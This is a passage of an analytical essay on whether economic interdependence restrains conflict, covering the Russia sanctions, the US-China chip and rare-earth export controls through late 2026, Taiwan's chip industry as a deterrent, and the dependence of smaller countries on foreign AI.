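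Russian commanders also seem to have expected to take Kyiv within days, before sanctions could have much effect. Vladimir Putin may even have foreseen every economic loss and invaded anyway because he valued control of Ukraine more. His July 2021 essay, which argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, suggests that he valued it highly. The war is therefore good evidence that large economic ties can fail to restrain a leader, but it does not show whether Putin misjudged the losses or accepted them.

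Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves within days of the invasion. McDonald's sold its roughly 850 Russian restaurants. By the last quarter of 2025, according to Eurostat, EU imports from Russia had fallen by 90% and exports to it by 61%. Some companies left without being ordered to, and buyers of Russian nickel found other suppliers even though the EU never banned it.

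But the losses came slowly. Energy prices soared, and the EU's energy trade deficit with Russia peaked at €42.7 billion in the second quarter of 2022, just after the invasion. Russia then sold its oil to India and China at a discount. Its economy shrank by less than 2% in 2022 and grew the following year, helped by military spending. This fits the model of Martin and colleagues, in which trade with other countries makes a lost partner easier to replace. Gas was harder to redirect because the pipelines ran to Europe. The state gas company, Gazprom, lost about $7 billion in 2023.

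Russia also tried to use Europe's dependence on its gas. It cut gas deliveries during 2022, and in August European prices rose to more than ten times their usual level. European governments kept supporting Ukraine and looked for gas elsewhere. The United States supplied 29% of the EU's liquefied gas in 2021 and 53% in 2025, so Europe replaced much of its dependence on Russia with dependence on the United States. In January 2026 EU governments adopted a ban on Russian gas, which took effect that March with transition periods for existing contracts, according to the Council of the EU.

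The gas trade continued through almost three years of fighting. Russian gas flowed through Ukraine to European customers until the end of 2024, and both governments earned money from it.

Russia has not attacked Germany or any other NATO member. Commercial peace theory would predict this, but NATO's nuclear weapons and its promise of mutual defence would also explain it. The war in Ukraine was still under discussion when Putin met the American and Chinese presidents in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). By then Russia had little European trade left to lose by fighting on.

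### Weaponized interdependence

Western governments also cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. Farrell and Newman (2019) had explained in *Weaponised interdependence* why such a service can become a weapon. Companies tend to join whatever network others already use, so business concentrates in a few hubs. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

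Nobody designed these hubs for coercion, but a government that controls one can use it to watch what passes through or to shut an opponent out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building whose occupants one person could observe, and the chokepoint effect. A government can use them only under certain conditions:

- The network runs through a few hubs that its users cannot easily avoid.
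- The government has physical or legal control over those hubs, or has allies who share it.
- Its own laws and agencies allow it to give orders to whoever runs them.

SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States needs European help to exclude a bank from it. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could gather information through the internet by itself but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off from it.

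Earlier liberal writers expected dependence to be mostly mutual and to become more equal over time. Farrell and Newman argue that networks grow more unequal instead. Their theory fits finance better than it fits oil, which has many sellers. That helps explain why Russia could find new buyers for its oil but could not recover its frozen reserves.

*Weaponised interdependence* is about power in networks as a whole, but an older argument by the economist Albert Hirschman about pairs of countries also applies. As *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) recounts, he argued that a country depends more on a trading partner the harder that partner is to replace.

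Supplier concentration gives a rough idea of how hard the inputs to AI would be to replace. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal ones score 4 × 25², or 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

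| Input | Main suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | The Dutch company ASML | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | China | About 9,800 |
| Graphite processing | China | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 8,100 |
| Advanced chip packaging | The Taiwanese company TSMC | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | Several companies | 1,410 |
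| Use of leading AI models | About a dozen companies | About 1,150 |

The United States and its partners control the machines, and China controls the minerals. Higher prices for most of these minerals would do little harm, because they are a small part of a finished product's cost. If a $30,000 car contains $20 of rare earths and their price triples, the car costs $40 more. But if the rare earths don't arrive, the factory may be unable to finish the car. Akimitsu also finds that mineral reserves are much less concentrated than refining. Other countries could therefore build their own refineries, although this takes years.

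### Chips and rare earths, 2022 to 2026

The United States has blocked exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. American officials wanted to keep China behind in military uses of AI.

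China responded first by restricting exports of minor metals. It required export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its chip rules.

In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other above 100%, and China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Carmakers in the United States and Europe ran short of rare-earth magnets, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week. The US government suspended sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the suspension in July as China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

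China went much further that October. It added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese material, a method the United States had long used for chips, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Donald Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea. Trump lowered tariffs and suspended a rule that extended American export bans to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Xi paused the October controls for a year, resumed soybean purchases and promised action on fentanyl ingredients. In December Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an AI chip one generation behind its best.

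Presidents Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026. They set up a Board of Trade and a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, agreed to communicate better about the risks of AI, and extended the truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

November 2026 brought both concessions and new restrictions. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October controls until the same January date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A week later the United States announced new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres anywhere need a licence to use advanced American chips to supply significant computing power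 to companies headquartered in China. Sellers also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though shipments to many American buyers are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must also identify their users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule therefore lets Washington both see who is using the chips and deny access to them, the two advantages that Farrell and Newman describe.

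China criticised the rule but did not restore its own suspended bans. Five days after the rule took effect, it extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony export ban until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It kept its ban on selling goods with military uses to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It also kept its April 2025 licence requirements.

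### Did the chokepoints restrain either side?

The chokepoints restrained both governments to some extent. Each time one government seriously harmed the other in 2025, the other retaliated and both retreated within weeks or months. In November 2026 Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one buyer of Nvidia chips to avoid a "blow up" with China. This is the kind of direct evidence that Gartzke and Lupu could not find for the peaceful crises before 1914, although Trump was guessing at the secretary's motive.

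But the restraint applied to economic coercion. Neither government was about to go to war over soybeans or magnets, so the truce does not show that trade prevented a war. The truce did not end the coercion either. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the 2025 escalation. It quotes a former Chinese official as saying that Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises step by step. Gradual delivery leaves a supplier with something to withhold if the other side breaks the deal.

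Both countries have also tried to end their dependence on each other. The American government bought a stake in the rare-earth miner MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed a minimum price for its output. China has put tens of billions of dollars into its chip industry, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed.

An example with invented numbers helps explain why. A manufacturer would lose 500 if its rare earth supply were cut off, and a second supplier would cost 20 a year. If the manufacturer puts the chance of a cut-off at 2% a year, its expected loss is 10 a year, so it does without the second supplier. After one real cut-off, it may raise its estimate to 10%, which makes the expected loss 50 a year, so it pays for the second supplier. A government that uses a chokepoint therefore gives those it cuts off a reason to develop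 other sources of supply.

Growth has the same effect. If AI makes the factory's output worth ten times as much, a cut-off would cost 5,000. Even with a 2% chance of a cut-off, the factory's expected loss is 100, so it pays for the second source although nobody has threatened it. AI wealth could therefore make rivals less dependent on each other even if trade between them remained profitable. This worry is separate from the claim that AGI would shrink the gains from trade.

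The period in which both countries are reducing their dependence on each other could be unstable. If the United States expects to have enough rare earths of its own by 2030, China's leverage is greatest before then, and Chinese leaders may prefer to use it while they can. American officials could reason the same way about chips. Copeland's theory adds to the concern, since it holds that pessimism about future trade makes conflict more attractive.

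Trade can also make people at home want less of it. A commentary from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026) points to the "China shock", in which imports from China benefited Americans overall but some workers and towns lost their livelihoods. Their anger increased support for protectionism. Because many voters wanted less trade with China, the American government had a reason to reduce it even without fearing war or blackmail.

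### Taiwan's chip industry as a shield

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, an island democracy that China claims as its territory. *Silicon Shield* (2001), by the journalist Craig Addison, popularised the idea that chips protect the island. If China attacked, it would lose supplies that its own industry needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend the factories.

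Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that China's output would fall by about 17%. China could not expect to capture Taiwan's chip plants in working order by invading.

It is much harder to show that Taiwan's chip industry has deterred a Chinese invasion. China did not invade in the 1950s either, when the island had no chip industry. The difficulty of crossing the strait and the presence of the American navy can explain much of China's restraint, both then and since. China has also held repeated large military exercises around Taiwan since 2022, so chips have not prevented coercion.

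American export controls may also be making Taiwan's chip plants less of a deterrent to a Chinese attack. The controls prevent TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese companies, so China has less to lose if the plants stop. Suppose China and the United States would once have lost 100 each if the plants were destroyed. If the controls cut China's loss to 50 while the growth of AI raises the American loss to 200, China still loses by destroying them. But a Chinese government that cared mainly about its position relative to the United States would gain 150 by that measure, which would give it a reason to target the plants. However, China would lose more than chips in a war, and the danger of nuclear escalation would remain.

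The growth of AI has given the United States a stronger reason to defend Taiwan for now, because American AI companies depend heavily on TSMC. That may change as TSMC invests $165 billion in the United States, mainly in Arizona, since an American president who could get enough chips there might be less willing to fight for Taiwan. Taiwan's government has tried to slow this shift by keeping TSMC's newest processes on the island.

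Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. The threat would remove any hope of capturing the plants, but it would deter only a government that wanted the chips. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and Chinese leaders describe the issue as one of national unity.

China might also weaken the shield without fighting. At Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in relations. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted by AsiaOne, thinks China has already gained from a change in the American stance. If the United States has softened its position partly to maintain its supply of rare earths, interdependence has helped it avoid a clash with China but left Taiwan worse off.

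### Countries that depend on foreign AI

Most countries have neither leading AI companies nor a chokepoint like TSMC. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier AI developer and warns that they could grow richer in absolute terms while losing nearly all their influence. He says that when Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected users in April 2026, the first list included no company or government outside the United States. The American government later used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic and in effect cut off worldwide access to Claude Fable 5, then the leading model.

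Akimitsu's low score for AI models, about 1,150, could falsely reassure these countries. It counts each company separately, but a government can order all the companies under its jurisdiction to stop selling. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's computing capacity in AI chip clusters and China had 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Counting by country gives a score of at least 75² + 15², or 5,850, compared with 1,410 for cloud companies.

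Many governments have responded by trying to build their own AI. Segal doubts that middle powers such as Japan or India can catch up if AI keeps requiring enormous computing power, and Leicht thinks protecting inferior national systems would hold back the rest of a country's economy. Self-sufficient countries would be in less danger of coercion, but they would give up much of the abundance from AI.

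Leicht would rather see such countries bargain. They could offer sites and electricity for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models. He thinks Washington would find it hard to break the deal because it would lose computing power that American companies had already paid for. This is sensible, but the protection may be limited, because even if the host can cut off the electricity, the owner can withhold the models or stop replacing ageing chips. The November 2026 rule also shows that Washington claims authority over American chips long after they have left the country.

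A bolder plan published by Forethought suggests that allies in the chip supply chain should be willing to supply China instead if the United States denies them its best AI. Allies could also demand "kill switches", meaning some way to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access. This addresses a real commitment problem, because the United States might withdraw access once it was strong enough to do without its allies.

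However, if the United States planned to break the agreement, it would have a reason to disable the kill switch first, or to act against the allies who hold it. In a crisis, the allies might fear losing the switch and use it early. The plan would make Washington's promise more believable by giving friendly countries the means to attack one another, but it would sometimes give them a motive as well.
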